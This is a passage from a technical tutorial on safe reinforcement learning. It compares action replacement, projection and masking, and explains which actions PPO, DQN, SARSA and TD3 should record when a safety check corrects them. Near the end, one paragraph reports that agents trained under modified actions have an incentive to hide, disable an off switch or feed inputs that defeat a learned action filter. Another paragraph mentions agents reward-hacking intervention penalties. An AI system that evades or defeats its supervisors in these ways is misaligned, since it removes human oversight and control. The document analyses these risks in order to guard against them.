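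For example, suppose a cart drives towards a wall h metres away, and its action is its speed. Driving at speed â reduces h at the rate â, so with α(h) = 2h the condition becomes â ≤ 2h. At 1.5 metres, the limit is 3 metres per second, so the check reduces a proposed speed of 5 to 3 and leaves a proposed speed of 2 unchanged.

Suppose the cart makes four decisions per second and the policy keeps proposing 5. After one step at 3 metres per second, the wall is 0.75 metres away and the limit is 1.5. Both halve again at every step. Krasowski and colleagues observed a similar effect in their experiments. Projection puts the action on the edge of the safe set, which often leaves a smaller safe set at the next step, and a few unsafe proposals in a row can make it very small. They suggest that future methods project to a point inside the set and learn how far from the edge it should be.

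Predictive control gives another form of the problem, in which the solver looks for a whole plan of L actions:

minimise dist(a, a₀) over a₀, …, a_{L−1}
subject to s₀ = s and s_{l+1} = g(s_l, a_l),
with s₁, …, s_{L−1} safe and s_L in M

Here g predicts the next state, and M is the region where a known controller can take over. The system executes a₀ and then solves the problem again from the new state. The version above assumes g is exact. With bounded disturbances, a robust version has to satisfy the constraints for every disturbance within the bounds. Moving obstacles are harder to handle because M may change over time, and Krasowski and colleagues know of no straightforward way to preserve the safety proof when it does.

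Krasowski and colleagues found that small numerical errors can leave the projection solver without a solution, even though a provably safe state always has at least one safe action. A projected action typically lies on the edge of the safe set, so a tiny rounding error can carry the system across it. The system then has to follow the rest of its previous plan or call a failsafe controller. The verification also needs a margin for such errors, because they can make the executed action unsafe.

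Krasowski and colleagues advise against projection unless engineers already have a barrier function or a predictive controller for their system. When actions are continuous, projection works with an unmodified learning algorithm, although some policy gradient methods may need a corrected gradient.

### Masking

With discrete actions, masking checks every action in the current state, sets the probability of the rejected ones to zero, and scales up the others so they sum to 1:

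π_m(a|s) = φ(s, a) · π(a|s) / Σ π(b|s), with the sum over all b in Aφ(s)

Masking requires a learning algorithm that accepts a list of permitted actions as an extra input. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* notes that PPO and DQN have versions that do this, and that masking can be hard to add to an algorithm without such a version. Masking also needs a reasonably large safe set. If engineers can verify only one or two actions in the time available, the agent has almost nothing to explore, whereas failsafe replacement still works.

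A program also needs a rule for states in which no action is acceptable. In those states, the 2026 shielding library offers the agent the least risky actions. Under a hard guarantee, the agent should never reach such a state, so engineers should treat reaching one as a sign that an assumption behind the check is false.

A continuous action space has no list of actions to check. Krasowski and colleagues instead rescale the whole action space A to fit inside the safe set:

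executed action = (a − min A) · (max Aφ − min Aφ) / (max A − min A) + min Aφ

The calculation treats each dimension of the action separately. Suppose the cart can drive at any velocity from −8 to 8 metres per second and stands between two walls, each 2 metres away. The barrier condition limits it to velocities from −4 to 4, so rescaling halves every proposed velocity.

This method requires both sets to be boxes with the same centre and sides parallel to the axes. If the wall on the left were further away, velocities from −8 to 4 might be safe, but the largest centred box would still run from −4 to 4, so the cart could never back away from the nearby wall at full speed.

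### Which actions reach the environment

Suppose that in the third cell of the shelf, the policy goes left with probability 0.5, stays with probability 0.3, and goes right, over the ledge, with probability 0.2. The safety function rejects going right.

| | Left | Stay | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proposed by the policy | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Executed with masking | 0.625 | 0.375 | 0 |
| Executed with random replacement | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0 |
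| Executed with failsafe replacement, if the failsafe action is to stay | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |

Masking keeps the 5 to 3 ratio between the probabilities of going left and staying. Random replacement splits the probability of going right evenly between those two actions, which changes the ratio to 3 to 2. The agent therefore explores more and follows its learned preferences less.

The differences are larger with continuous actions. Suppose the cart's policy proposes velocities between 2 and 6 with equal probability. The safety function accepts only velocities from −4 to 4, so it rejects half of the proposals.

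| Method | Executed velocities | Average |
|---|---|---|
| None | Evenly between 2 and 6 | 4 |
| Random replacement | Half evenly between −4 and 4, half evenly between 2 and 4 | 1.5 |
| Failsafe replacement, standing still | Half at exactly 0, half evenly between 2 and 4 | 1.5 |
| Projection | Half at exactly 4, half evenly between 2 and 4 | 3.5 |
| Masking by rescaling | Evenly between 1 and 3 | 2 |

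Projection stays closest to the action the policy proposed, but the cart drives at its limit half the time. Rescaling avoids concentrating actions at the limit because it maps the whole action space smoothly onto the safe set. However, it also changes proposals that were already safe. A proposed velocity of 2 becomes 1 here, and would become something else in a state with a different safe set.

### The correction as part of the environment

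When the safety check replaces or projects actions, the executed actions no longer follow the current policy's probabilities. Krasowski and colleagues note that this might be a problem for on-policy algorithms. Hunt and colleagues get around it by treating the correction as part of the environment. The agent's action is then the one it proposed, and whatever happens to the proposal afterwards is a consequence of that action.

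Formally, the agent learns in a modified Markov decision process with the same states and actions but a different transition function and reward. Let ψ(b|s) be the probability that the replacement function returns action b in state s. Then

T′(s′|s, a) = T(s′|s, a) if φ(s, a) = 1, and Σ ψ(b|s) · T(s′|s, b) otherwise
r′(s, a) = r(s, a) if φ(s, a) = 1, and Σ ψ(b|s) · r(s, b) otherwise

where both sums run over the safe actions. Hunt and colleagues defined this process for random replacement with discrete actions, where ψ(b|s) is 1 divided by the number of safe actions. Krasowski and colleagues extended it to any replacement rule and to continuous actions, for which integrals take the place of the sums. Projection fits the same scheme, except that the substitute also depends on the proposed action.

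The modified process has no unsafe actions, since proposing one only leads to a safe substitute. Hunt and colleagues' proof that an algorithm can still find the best safe policy under their check compares policies in both directions:

1. Take any policy that only chooses safe actions. No correction ever occurs, so it reaches the same states with the same probabilities and earns the same expected reward in both processes.
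2. Take any policy π′ in the modified process. Add its probability of proposing unsafe actions, in equal parts, to the safe actions. The result is a safe policy for the original environment, and its transition probabilities and expected rewards there equal those of π′ in the modified process.
3. The best policy in the modified process therefore earns exactly as much as the best safe policy in the original one.

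In the shelf example, the second step turns the proposed probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 into 0.6, 0.4 and 0. In this proof, "safe" means accepted by φ, so an overly cautious safety function can still reduce reward.

An on-policy algorithm that records its proposed actions remains on-policy in this process. The recorded actions follow the current policy because any correction happens after the policy has chosen. The modified transition probabilities T′ drop out of the policy gradient, just as the environment's did in the earlier derivation. PPO can therefore train under replacement or projection without importance weights for the corrections. If the algorithm records the executed actions instead, its data come from a different policy.

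The modified process also shows what the agent learns from an unsafe proposal. In the third cell with one step left, staying earns 1 and going left earns 0. Random replacement makes a proposal to go right worth 0.5, the average of the two. Under the policy above, the value of the cell is 0.5 × 0 + 0.3 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.4, so proposing to go right has an advantage of 0.1. At first, the algorithm makes this proposal slightly more likely. Once the policy stays most of the time, the value of the cell rises above 0.5, the advantage becomes negative, and the agent learns to stop proposing to go right.

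If the failsafe action is to stay, a proposal to go right is worth 1, the same as a proposal to stay. The agent has no reason to prefer either and may rely on the correction indefinitely. Hunt and colleagues therefore prefer random replacement, arguing that it gives unsafe proposals a higher variance, which the agent will probably learn to avoid. But maximising the expected return does not in itself discourage variance. The example suggests a simpler explanation, that a random safe action is usually worse than the best one. Penalising the reward for unsafe proposals can also restore the difference in value.

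Several practical designs violate the condition that corrections follow a fixed rule throughout training. If the system substitutes the safe action with the highest learned value, the substitute changes as the values change. A barrier function that learns its disturbance bounds from data also changes during training. In predictive control with a backup plan, the correction can depend on the previous plan, so the agent's state would have to include that plan.

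Changes in how the safety check corrects actions cause more trouble for an off-policy algorithm that stores proposed actions than for an on-policy one. The off-policy algorithm's replay buffer still contains outcomes from old corrections, and the same proposed actions would no longer produce those outcomes. The on-policy algorithm discards such data after one round.

### Masking inside PPO

Masked PPO samples from π_m and uses π_m again in its update. The algorithm therefore has to store the mask with each transition. The ratio in PPO's objective becomes

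ρ = π_m(a|s) / π_m,old(a|s)

with the same mask in both probabilities.

Applying the mask only while collecting data introduces an error that is easy to miss. In the shelf example, staying has a masked probability of 0.375, but the update would use the unmasked 0.3. The ratio would then be 0.8, the lower end of the usual clip range, before the policy had changed. The ratio for going left would also be 0.8, because for every safe action it equals the total probability of the safe actions. If the policy gave going right a probability of 0.3, the ratio would be 0.7, and PPO's clipping would remove the gradient from every sample from this state that has a negative advantage.

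Hunt and colleagues warn that sampling from renormalised probabilities may interfere with training, because the agent then samples from a different distribution than the one it learned. Applying the mask during both sampling and the policy update removes this mismatch, because the algorithm then trains the same masked distribution that the agent samples from.

The masked policy has a value of 0.375 in the third cell, so with softmax preferences, as in the earlier example, the average updates are −0.23 for going left, 0.23 for staying, and 0 for going right. Data from this cell therefore never lowers the preference for going right. That preference can rise, because the same network learns in the second cell that going right is good. This does no harm while the mask is active, but the agent may go over the ledge if the mask is removed after training.

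### Masking inside DQN

DQN needs the mask in three places. When the agent explores, it draws its random action from the safe set. Otherwise, it takes the safe action with the highest estimated value. And when the algorithm computes its target, it takes the maximum over the safe actions of the next state:

r + γ · max Q(s′, a′), with the maximum over all a′ in Aφ(s′)

The third change is the easiest to forget, since the agent behaves safely without it. Suppose a transition earned a reward of 1, γ is 0.9, and the network estimates the values of the three actions in the next state as 4, 3 and 7. The third action is unsafe, so the agent has never tried it and cannot correct the estimate of 7. The target is 1 + 0.9 × 4 = 4.6 with the mask and 1 + 0.9 × 7 = 7.3 without it. As in offline training, the error would spread, and the agent would seek out states because of an action it can never take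 there.

The algorithm should store the next state's mask in the replay buffer. The agent computes this mask anyway when it reaches that state, and storing it takes one bit per action. DQN reuses each transition many times, so rerunning φ each time would waste computation. If engineers change φ during training, they have to recompute the stored masks.

Under action replacement, a DQN that records proposed actions needs no mask in its target. The agent can propose the unsafe action, observe the reward from the substitute, and correct the estimate of 7. The maximum over all actions the agent can propose is then the right target for the modified process.

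Masking has worked with both on-policy and off-policy algorithms in real-time strategy games. *Excluding the Irrelevant* (Stolz, Krasowski and colleagues, 2024) cites an on-policy study in which agents learned more efficiently with masking than with penalties for invalid actions, and in which masking also worked better with large numbers of actions. The paper also cites a later off-policy study with similar results.

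### Continuous masks beyond boxes

A box fits the safe set poorly when the dimensions of an action depend on each other. Suppose a small aircraft has two rotors with settings a₁ and a₂ between −1 and 1. Their sum makes it climb, and their difference makes it rotate. If the only safety limit is that the settings differ by at most 0.4, the safe set is a diagonal strip that covers 36 per cent of the action space. The largest box inside it covers 4 per cent, so rescaling to a box would discard eight ninths of the safe actions, including every fast climb. On a two-dimensional quadrotor with actions of this kind, Stolz and colleagues often could not find a suitable box.

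Their three methods work with convex sets, which contain the straight line between any two of their points.

The ray mask moves an action along the line that connects it to the centre c of the safe set:

executed action = c + (λ_safe / λ_all) · (a − c)

Here λ_safe and λ_all are the distances from c to the edge of the safe set and to the edge of the action space, both in the direction of a. In the rotor example, a proposal of (0.5, 0.5) stays unchanged because the strip reaches the edge of the action space in that direction. A proposal of (0.5, −0.5) would rotate the aircraft too fast and becomes (0.1, −0.1).

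The generator mask describes the safe set as a zonotope, which is the set of points c + Gβ where each entry of β lies between −1 and 1, and lets the policy choose β directly. Three columns of G describe the strip: (0.8, 0.8) for both rotors together, and (0.2, 0) and (0, 0.2) for small individual adjustments. The policy then has three outputs instead of two, and any choice of β gives a safe action. G must have the same number of columns in every state because a policy network cannot change its number of outputs during training.

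The distributional mask is the continuous counterpart of discrete masking. It sets the policy's probability density to zero outside the safe set and scales up the rest. For the cart above, this would give velocities evenly distributed between 2 and 4. There is no simple formula for drawing such samples in several dimensions, so the method uses a random walk inside the safe set. The correct gradient also includes the derivative of the scaling factor, which the authors could not compute for zonotopes and left out. They say this omission introduces "an off-policy bias", which may explain why this mask converged slightly worse.

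The ray mask avoids this problem. Its mapping does not depend on the policy's weights, so ∇log π has the same value for the executed action as for the proposed one. PPO's gradient is therefore the same whether engineers treat the mask as part of the policy or as part of the environment. The same is true of the simpler method, rescaling to a box, because it is a special case of the ray mask.

Stolz and colleagues tested all three masks with PPO on four tasks, using ten random seeds for each configuration. In the first task, an agent had to reach a goal behind an obstacle. In the second and third, it had to stabilise a quadrotor. In the fourth, a simulated two-legged robot walked under a limit on its total power, which was a technical constraint and not a safety limit.

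| Average return after training | Obstacle | 2D quadrotor | 3D quadrotor | Walking robot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permitted share of the action space | 70% | 28% | 25% | 8% |
| PPO without mask | −71.0 | −0.80 | −1.00 | 1 |
| Random replacement | −60.2 | −0.25 | −0.68 | 235 |
| Ray mask | −20.5 | −0.26 | −0.63 | 1,942 |
| Generator mask | 18.6 | −0.25 | −0.68 | 1,444 |
| Distributional mask | −13.7 | −0.23 | −0.66 | Too slow to test |

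Masking clearly beat replacement in the obstacle and walking tasks, and made little difference on the quadrotors. Based on the first three tasks, the authors suggest that masking works better when the permitted set is not too small. The walking robot doesn't fit this pattern, because it had the smallest permitted set but benefited most from masking. However, its set was the same in every state, which may have made learning with the mask easier.

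These masks still need a single convex set. If a vehicle can safely pass an obstacle on the left or the right, its safe actions form two separate sets, and none of the three methods covers both.

The experiments also don't show how the masks affect off-policy algorithms. Stolz and colleagues expect the ray and generator masks to work with TD3 in principle, but say someone must first derive their effect on the gradient for each algorithm. An engineer who wants to use TD3 or SAC before then can put the ray mask in the environment, where it acts as a fixed correction.

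### What each method costs

The safety check often takes more computation than the correction itself, so the main question is how much of the safe set a method needs. Failsafe replacement needs only one verified action. Discrete masking requires checking every action, and continuous masking requires a description of the whole safe set.

| Method | Work at each step | How the work grows | Demands on the learning algorithm |
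|---|---|---|---|
| Failsafe replacement | One check, sometimes one controller call | Ideally constant in the number of actions | None |
| Random replacement | Sampling from the safe set | Linear in the number of discrete actions if the whole set is needed | None |
| Projection with a barrier function | One quadratic program | Polynomial | Continuous actions |
| Projection with predictive control | One search for a plan of L steps | Depends on L and the dynamics | Continuous actions |
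| Discrete masking | A check of every action | Linear in the number of actions | A masked version |
| Generator mask | One matrix multiplication, given the set | Quadratic in the action dimensions | Normally distributed policy with one output per column of G |
| Ray mask | Finding two edge points, given the set | Polynomial in the action dimensions | None if the mask is in the environment |
| Distributional mask | A random walk, given the set | Cubic in the action dimensions | Sampling and gradients from the masked distribution |

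For the walking robot, Stolz and colleagues report that computation took 1.6 times as long as plain PPO with the generator mask, 2.5 times with replacement, 2.7 times with the ray mask, and about 170 times with the distributional mask. The permitted set in that task never changed, and a safety function that computes a new set in every state adds to these times. Stolz and colleagues acknowledge that computing a tight set can take more computation than the extra samples a standard algorithm would need. In a fast simulator, masking may therefore reduce the number of samples needed and still lengthen training. On a physical robot, the check must also finish before the next action is due.

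## Recording the proposed or the executed action

When the safety function changes an action, the algorithm can train on the action the policy proposed, the action the environment received, or both. For an on-policy algorithm, the wrong choice biases the updates wherever the safety function intervenes. An off-policy algorithm can learn correctly from either action, though each choice has pitfalls.

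### Four learning tuples

The algorithm trains on learning tuples, each of which records a state, action, next state and reward. Krasowski and colleagues distinguish four kinds. All four record the next state the system actually reached and the reward it received, apart from any penalty.

- The naive tuple contains the proposed action.
- The adaption penalty tuple also contains the proposed action, but subtracts a penalty from the reward if φ rejected that action.
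- The safe action tuple contains the executed action.
- With "both", the algorithm trains on an adaption penalty tuple and a safe action tuple after each intervention.

If φ accepts the proposal, all four give the same record. They differ if φ rejects it. Suppose the agent is in the third cell of the shelf with one step remaining, and the designer has changed the reward so that going left earns 2.5 and staying earns 0. The agent proposes to go right, over the ledge, and the safety check makes it go left instead. The penalty is 1.

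| Tuple | Recorded action | Recorded reward | What the algorithm learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | Right | 2.5 | Proposing to go right earns 2.5 |
| Adaption penalty | Right | 1.5 | Proposing to go right earns 2.5 and costs 1 |
| Safe action | Left | 2.5 | Going left earns 2.5 |
| Both | Right, then left | 1.5, then 2.5 | Both of the above |

The naive record is correct in the modified decision process from the previous section, where a safe action replaces any unsafe one the policy proposes, even though going right does not itself earn 2.5. The safe action record is also correct, since going left has the same result whether the policy or the safety check chose it.

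An algorithm that learns action values needs only correct records. A policy gradient also needs each action to appear in the data as often as the policy chooses it, which is true of proposed actions but not of executed ones.

Of the twenty general methods in the survey by Krasowski and colleagues, eight use the naive tuple, six use the adaption penalty and two use the safe action. For the other four, the survey lists a special algorithm, a check added only at deployment, or no tuple. The two safe-action methods, by Alshiekh and colleagues and by Cheng and colleagues, train on executed actions, and both include an on-policy algorithm. Cheng and colleagues add the filter's earlier corrections to the policy's output, which brings the proposed action closer to the executed one.

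### The effect on a policy gradient

Suppose the policy in the third cell goes left with probability 0.5, stays with 0.3 and goes right with 0.2, and the system replaces unsafe proposals with a random safe action. Proposing to go right then earns 1.25 on average, halfway between the 2.5 for going left and the 0 for staying. The value of the cell is 0.5 × 2.5 + 0.3 × 0 + 0.2 × 1.25 = 1.5, so the advantages are +1 for going left, −1.5 for staying and −0.25 for proposing to go right.

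With softmax preferences, the average update to the preference for action i is

g(i) = d(i) · A(i) − π(i) · Ā

where d(i) is the share of records that contain action i, and Ā is the mean advantage over all records. If the advantages are centred so that their mean is zero, the second term disappears and the update is d(i) · A(i).

When the proposed actions are recorded, the shares are the policy's probabilities. The mean advantage is 0.5 × 1 − 0.3 × 1.5 − 0.2 × 0.25 = 0, so the advantages don't need re-centring. Multiplying each share by its advantage gives updates of 0.5 × 1 = 0.5, 0.3 × (−1.5) = −0.45 and 0.2 × (−0.25) = −0.05.

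When training records the executed actions, each safe action gains half the probability of going right, so the shares are 0.6, 0.4 and 0. The mean advantage is 0.6 × 1 − 0.4 × 1.5 = 0, and the updates are 0.6, −0.6 and 0.

When the proposed actions are recorded with a penalty of 1, proposing to go right earns 0.25, which lowers the value of the cell to 1.3. The advantages relative to this value are 1.2, −1.3 and −1.05. Multiplying them by the policy's probabilities gives 0.6, −0.39 and −0.21.

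| Average update to the preference for | Left | Stay | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive tuple | 0.5 | −0.45 | −0.05 |
| Safe action tuple | 0.6 | −0.6 | 0 |
| Adaption penalty tuple, penalty of 1 | 0.6 | −0.39 | −0.21 |

With the safe action tuple, the algorithm never lowers the preference for going right, because going right never appears in the data. The probability of going right can still fall, but only as a side effect of a rising preference for going left. As under masking, updates from the second cell can also raise the preference for going right, but here each unsafe proposal reduces the reward, because a random safe action earns half as much as going left.

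The naive tuple lowers the preference only slightly, because a random substitute is not much worse than the policy's average choice. If a failsafe controller always substituted going left, proposing to go right would earn 2.5, and the naive update would raise the preference for going right by 0.15. With a penalty of 1, the update would lower it by 0.01. Penalties therefore matter most when the substitute is a good action.

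Using both tuples gives updates of about 0.73, −0.52 and −0.21 per step if the advantages stay centred on 1.3. These updates still discourage going right, but they no longer follow the policy gradient because the extra tuples contain actions the policy did not choose.

PPO's clipped ratio does not reveal the problem. If a program stores the executed action with the policy's probability for that action, the ratio starts at 1, where the clip has no effect. A program can also mistakenly store the executed action with the proposed action's probability. If the policy proposes going right, with probability 0.2, and the system goes left, which has probability 0.5 under the policy, the ratio starts at 0.5 / 0.2 = 2.5. This is far outside the clip range before the policy has changed.

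With continuous actions, the executed action may be one the policy would almost never choose. For a normally distributed policy with mean μ and standard deviation σ, recording action a moves the mean in proportion to Â · (a − μ) / σ². Suppose the cart's policy has a mean of 6 metres per second and a standard deviation of 0.5, while φ accepts velocities from −4 to 4. For a proposal one standard deviation from the mean, (a − μ) / σ² is 2 or −2. Projection to 4 gives −8. Random replacement gives −24 on average and can go as low as −40, so a few interventions can dominate the update. This fits an explanation Krasowski and colleagues offer for the poor results of the safe action tuple under replacement, which is that replacement usually changes the action more than projection does.

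### Why importance weights do not restore the signal

Data from a different behaviour policy would normally need importance weights. In the ledge example, the weights are 0.5 / 0.6 = 0.83 for going left and 0.3 / 0.4 = 0.75 for staying. They correct the shares of the two safe actions from 0.6 and 0.4 to 0.5 and 0.3.

The remaining 0.2 belongs to going right, which the system never executes, so there are no records of it to reweight. After re-centring, the updates are 0.47, −0.47 and 0, so the preference for going right still does not change. Importance weighting requires the behaviour policy to give a nonzero probability to every action the current policy might take, and a hard safety check prevents this by design.

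Projection maps many different unsafe proposals to the same executed action at the edge of the safe set, but a normally distributed policy has zero probability of proposing that exact value. The correct weight for these records is therefore zero, which discards every step where the check intervened.

Recording the proposed action avoids all of these problems. The naive tuple directly measures the missing information, which is how good it is to propose going right under the safety check.

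### Executed actions in Q-learning

Q-learning can train on executed actions because its target does not depend on what chose the action. Q-learning still needs the masked target described earlier.

Masking the target does not correct the value of the rejected action. Suppose a DQN estimates the values of going left, staying and going right in the third cell at 2.5, 0 and 4. Except when it explores, the agent proposes to go right, the system goes left or stays instead, and the algorithm updates the value of whichever action the system took. Data from this cell therefore never change the estimate of 4. The agent keeps proposing to go right and earns 1.25 on average, although its estimate of 2.5 for going left is already correct.

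This problem has several solutions. One is to let the agent choose only among safe actions, which amounts to masking. Another is to record the proposed actions, which lowers the estimate for going right to 1.25 and makes going left the preferred action. A third is to use both tuples, which is valid here because Q-learning does not need them in any particular proportion.

Langlois and Everitt (2021) studied the question more generally in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*. They extended the Markov decision process with a function that gives the probability of each executed action, depending on the state and the whole policy. This covers safety checks, human supervisors who interrupt an agent, and damaged motors. They proved that Q-learning on executed actions converges to the policy that would be best if nothing modified the actions.

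This is useful if a supervisor steps in during training but will be absent later. It is less useful under a permanent safety function, where the agent should plan for the actions it can take. Convergence also requires the agent to keep trying every action, which a hard check prevents.

Earlier experiments by Leike and colleagues had found that SARSA takes modifications into account and Q-learning ignores them. They suggested that the difference between on-policy and off-policy learning was the cause. Langlois and Everitt showed that this distinction does not predict the behaviour, because SARSA can go either way depending on which next action it uses in its target:

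- If the next action is the executed one, SARSA learns the true values of the behaviour under the safety check. In the third cell, the average is 0.6 × 2.5 + 0.4 × 0 = 1.5.
- If SARSA draws the next action from the policy, it ignores the modification, as Q-learning does. With the DQN's estimates, the average is 0.5 × 2.5 + 0.3 × 0 + 0.2 × 4 = 2.05, which includes the untrained value of going right.

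An on-policy algorithm can therefore learn correct values from executed actions. However, a policy that always picks the action with the highest value may never converge, because its choices affect the modifications, which in turn affect the values. Langlois and Everitt give an example in which no stable solution exists.

### Executed actions in actor-critic algorithms

DDPG, TD3 and SAC draw the next action in their targets from the current policy, like the second version of SARSA. If the replay buffer contains only executed actions, the critic has no training data on rejected ones, but computing the target may still require their values. The algorithm can avoid this by passing the next action through the safety check before the critic evaluates it.

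This can take a lot of computation. In the quadrotor settings described earlier, TD3 drew 1,024 transitions for each new step, so it would need about 1,024 extra checks per step. DQN can avoid these checks by using a stored mask, but a continuous policy proposes a new next action each time.

The actor's update has the same weakness because it moves the policy towards actions with high estimated values, including unsafe ones whose overestimated values no new data can lower. Correcting the actor's action to a safe one before the critic evaluates it would help, but the gradient then has to account for the correction.

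If the buffer stores proposed actions, the critic learns what happens when the policy proposes each action, and the usual targets are correct without extra checks. Changing the correction rule makes these records outdated, but records of executed actions stay valid.

Engineers should therefore log both actions at every step, together with whether φ intervened. They can later build any of the four tuples, and a future offline learner will have the executed actions it needs. If the safety check sits in a wrapper around the environment, a standard training program has access only to the proposed actions, so engineers have to save the executed ones separately.

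### How a penalty works, and how it goes wrong

Unlike the penalties for safety violations described in the first section, a penalty for rejected proposals can be applied without the agent causing harm, and the safety guarantee does not depend on its size. In principle, the penalty also does not change which policy is best. The best safe policy can propose only safe actions, so it is never penalized, and the penalty can only lower the returns of other policies, which were no higher to begin with.

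The penalty is therefore meant to help the agent learn and to reduce interventions, which can be unpleasant in themselves. It may not be necessary for good final performance. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) found in experiments that agents trained under a sufficiently permissive filter eventually performed as well as unconstrained ones, and in some cases better.

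The simplest penalty is a constant. *Safety Filtering While Training* (2024) points out that a constant ignores how unsafe the proposal was, and reports the best results with a penalty equal to the squared size of the correction:

penalty = ‖proposed action − executed action‖²

Suppose projection limits the cart to 4 metres per second. A constant penalty is 1 for proposals of 4.1, 5 and 8. The squared penalty is 0.01, 1 and 16 respectively, so it strongly discourages large errors but barely affects a policy that stays just beyond the limit.

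The shape of the penalty matters particularly for DDPG and TD3, because their actors follow the critic's slope. Without a penalty, proposals of 5 and 8 have equal values because both lead to a velocity of 4, so the slope between them is zero. A constant penalty lowers both values equally, so the slope is still zero except near the limit. The squared penalty creates a slope towards the safe set everywhere outside it. PPO can also learn from a constant penalty if its samples include both safe and unsafe proposals, because it compares them directly.

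Under random replacement, the size of the correction is a poor measure of the mistake. A proposal of 5 could be replaced by any velocity between −4 and 4, so the squared penalty for the same mistake varies from 1 to 81. A constant penalty, or one based on the distance to the nearest safe action, avoids this noise. For discrete actions without a meaningful distance, only a constant penalty makes sense.

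Even a penalty that leaves the best policy unchanged can make an agent too cautious if its actions are partly random. Suppose the cart earns a reward equal to its velocity, projection limits it to 4, and the policy's proposals are normally distributed with a fixed standard deviation of 1. The mean that earns the most after the penalty depends on the size of the penalty:

| Constant penalty | Best mean proposal | Steps with an intervention |
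|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.3 | 62% |
| 10 | 2.3 | 5% |
| 100 | 1.3 | 0.3% |

The policy stays away from the limit because its randomness might take it past the limit. A smaller standard deviation reduces this effect, but exploration requires some randomness and SAC rewards it explicitly. Q-learning is less affected because its target assumes the best next action instead of a random one.

An agent can also avoid the penalty in ways the designer did not intend. It might stay in states where φ rejects almost no actions, for example by never driving out of a car park, or end the episode early if the penalties outweigh the remaining reward. Krasowski and colleagues warn that such reward hacking could make the adaption penalty fail altogether in some environments, although a constant penalty was enough in theirs.

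Langlois and Everitt describe a related risk for algorithms that maximise the total reward under modified actions. An agent trained with such an algorithm has an incentive to seek states where the supervisor interferes less, for example by hiding or by disabling an off switch. They cite an agent that learned to produce inputs that defeated a learned action filter. An agent cannot defeat a verified safety function in this way while the function's assumptions hold, but it might defeat a camera that supplies the function's input.

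### Fewer interventions without a penalty

In *Reducing Safety Interventions in Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Thumm, Pelat and Althoff (2023) looked for an alternative to penalties because these were hard to tune. Their safety check runs several times during each action, each time verifying the next short stretch of the planned movement followed by a complete stop. If the check fails, the robot follows the last verified stopping manoeuvre. People near the robot may find the sudden braking unpleasant, and the robot then needs time to recover.

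They first trained PPO with a constant penalty in a simulated task where a robot has to reach the correct button while avoiding moving obstacles. A penalty of 0.01 did not reduce the interventions. With a penalty of 0.1, the agent avoided interventions above all else and performed much worse. One likely reason is that the safety check had the exact positions of the obstacles, while the agent received only distance measurements. The agent could not always predict an intervention, so the surest way to avoid the penalty was to stay far away from everything.

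Thumm and colleagues therefore proposed two methods that check the whole action in advance, followed by a stop:

- Proactive replacement tries random actions until it finds one that passes this longer check. If none does, the robot takes a neutral action such as standing still.
- Proactive projection looks for the furthest point on the way to the intended position that the robot can reach without entering space an obstacle might occupy, and plans a movement there.

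Safety does not depend on either method succeeding, because the original safety check stays in place. The comparison also included a PPO-Lagrangian variant that tried to keep the total number of interventions below a limit.

In the simulated navigation tasks, proactive projection greatly reduced emergency stops. It earned slightly less reward than PPO with the safety check alone, but more than the Lagrangian agent. Proactive replacement was less effective because its random search often failed to find an acceptable action.

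The results were different for a robot arm working near a person. With the safety check alone, PPO triggered an emergency stop in 2.5 per cent of steps, and in up to 7.5 per cent early in training. Thumm and colleagues report that both proactive methods reduced the rate to about 0.25 per cent, which is one stop instead of ten in an episode of 400 steps. Replacement did not reduce performance, and projection reduced it only slightly. The Lagrangian agent did not achieve both good performance and few interventions, even after extensive tuning.

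These figures count emergency stops, not how often a proactive method changed the action. The policy may still have proposed many unsuitable actions that the extra layer corrected without an emergency stop. The result is good for the person beside the robot, but it does not mean that the policy learned to act safely on its own. Because the extra layer also changes actions, the algorithm still has to record either the proposed or the executed action.

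### Which action to record

Krasowski and colleagues recommend using the adaption penalty tuple where possible, and the safe action tuple only for off-policy algorithms. With discrete masking, the proposed and executed actions are the same, so there is no need to choose which to record.

Continuous masks that rescale the action need more care because they change almost every proposal. If the mask halves all velocities, a proposed velocity of 6 becomes 3. An algorithm that records 3 and learns to propose it will then drive at 1.5. The algorithm should therefore record the policy's output before rescaling.

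| Algorithm | Replacement | Projection | Masking |
|---|---|---|---|
| A2C, TRPO, PPO | Proposed action; add a constant penalty, especially with a failsafe controller | Proposed action; add a penalty, constant or based on the correction | Discrete: no difference, but use the mask in the update. Continuous: output before rescaling |
| SARSA | Proposed actions throughout, or executed actions throughout, including the next action in the target | Rarely applicable to discrete actions | No difference |
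| Q-learning, DQN | Proposed action with an ordinary target, or both; executed action alone only with masked targets and a safe choice of actions | Rarely applicable to discrete actions | No difference, but mask the target |
| DDPG, TD3, SAC | Proposed action with a penalty; executed action only if the target also corrects the next action | Proposed action with a penalty based on the correction; executed action under the same condition as for replacement | Output before rescaling |

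## When the update must account for the correction

An agent trained under a safety function can in principle reach the best policy the function allows. Its algorithm may need a different update rule, depending on where engineers place the correction. If the correction is part of the environment, the algorithm trains on proposed actions and keeps its update rule. If the correction is part of the policy, the executed action counts as the policy's output, and some update rules have to change.

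### The best policy under a perfect filter

Hunt and colleagues' proof compares the agent with the best policy that φ accepts, which may be worse than the best safe policy. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* removes this difference by assuming a perfect filter. Ω is the largest set of states in which the system can remain forever without failing. In every state of Ω, a perfect filter returns only actions that are certain to keep the system in Ω, and it leaves every such action unchanged.

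The theorem also assumes that all training episodes start in Ω, that rewards are bounded, and that neither the environment nor the filter changes over time. It then makes three claims:

1. The system stays in Ω throughout training, whatever the algorithm.
2. An algorithm that converges in ordinary Markov decision processes of this kind also converges under the filter.
3. If a policy comes within ε of the best possible return under the filter, then the policy and filter together come within ε of the best safe policy.

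The proof of the third claim compares two Bellman equations. One takes the maximum over all proposals, with the filter in place, and the other takes it over the safe actions only. The filter returns only safe actions, and it leaves a proposed action unchanged if it is safe, so the two maxima are equal. Each equation has only one solution because γ is less than 1, so the optimal values are equal too.

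A real safety function rejects some safe actions and therefore isn't perfect. Suppose every action from −1 to 1 is safe, φ accepts only −0.8 to 0.8, and the reward equals the action. The best accepted action then earns 0.8 instead of 1, and no algorithm can recover the difference. The theorem gives no bound on this loss.

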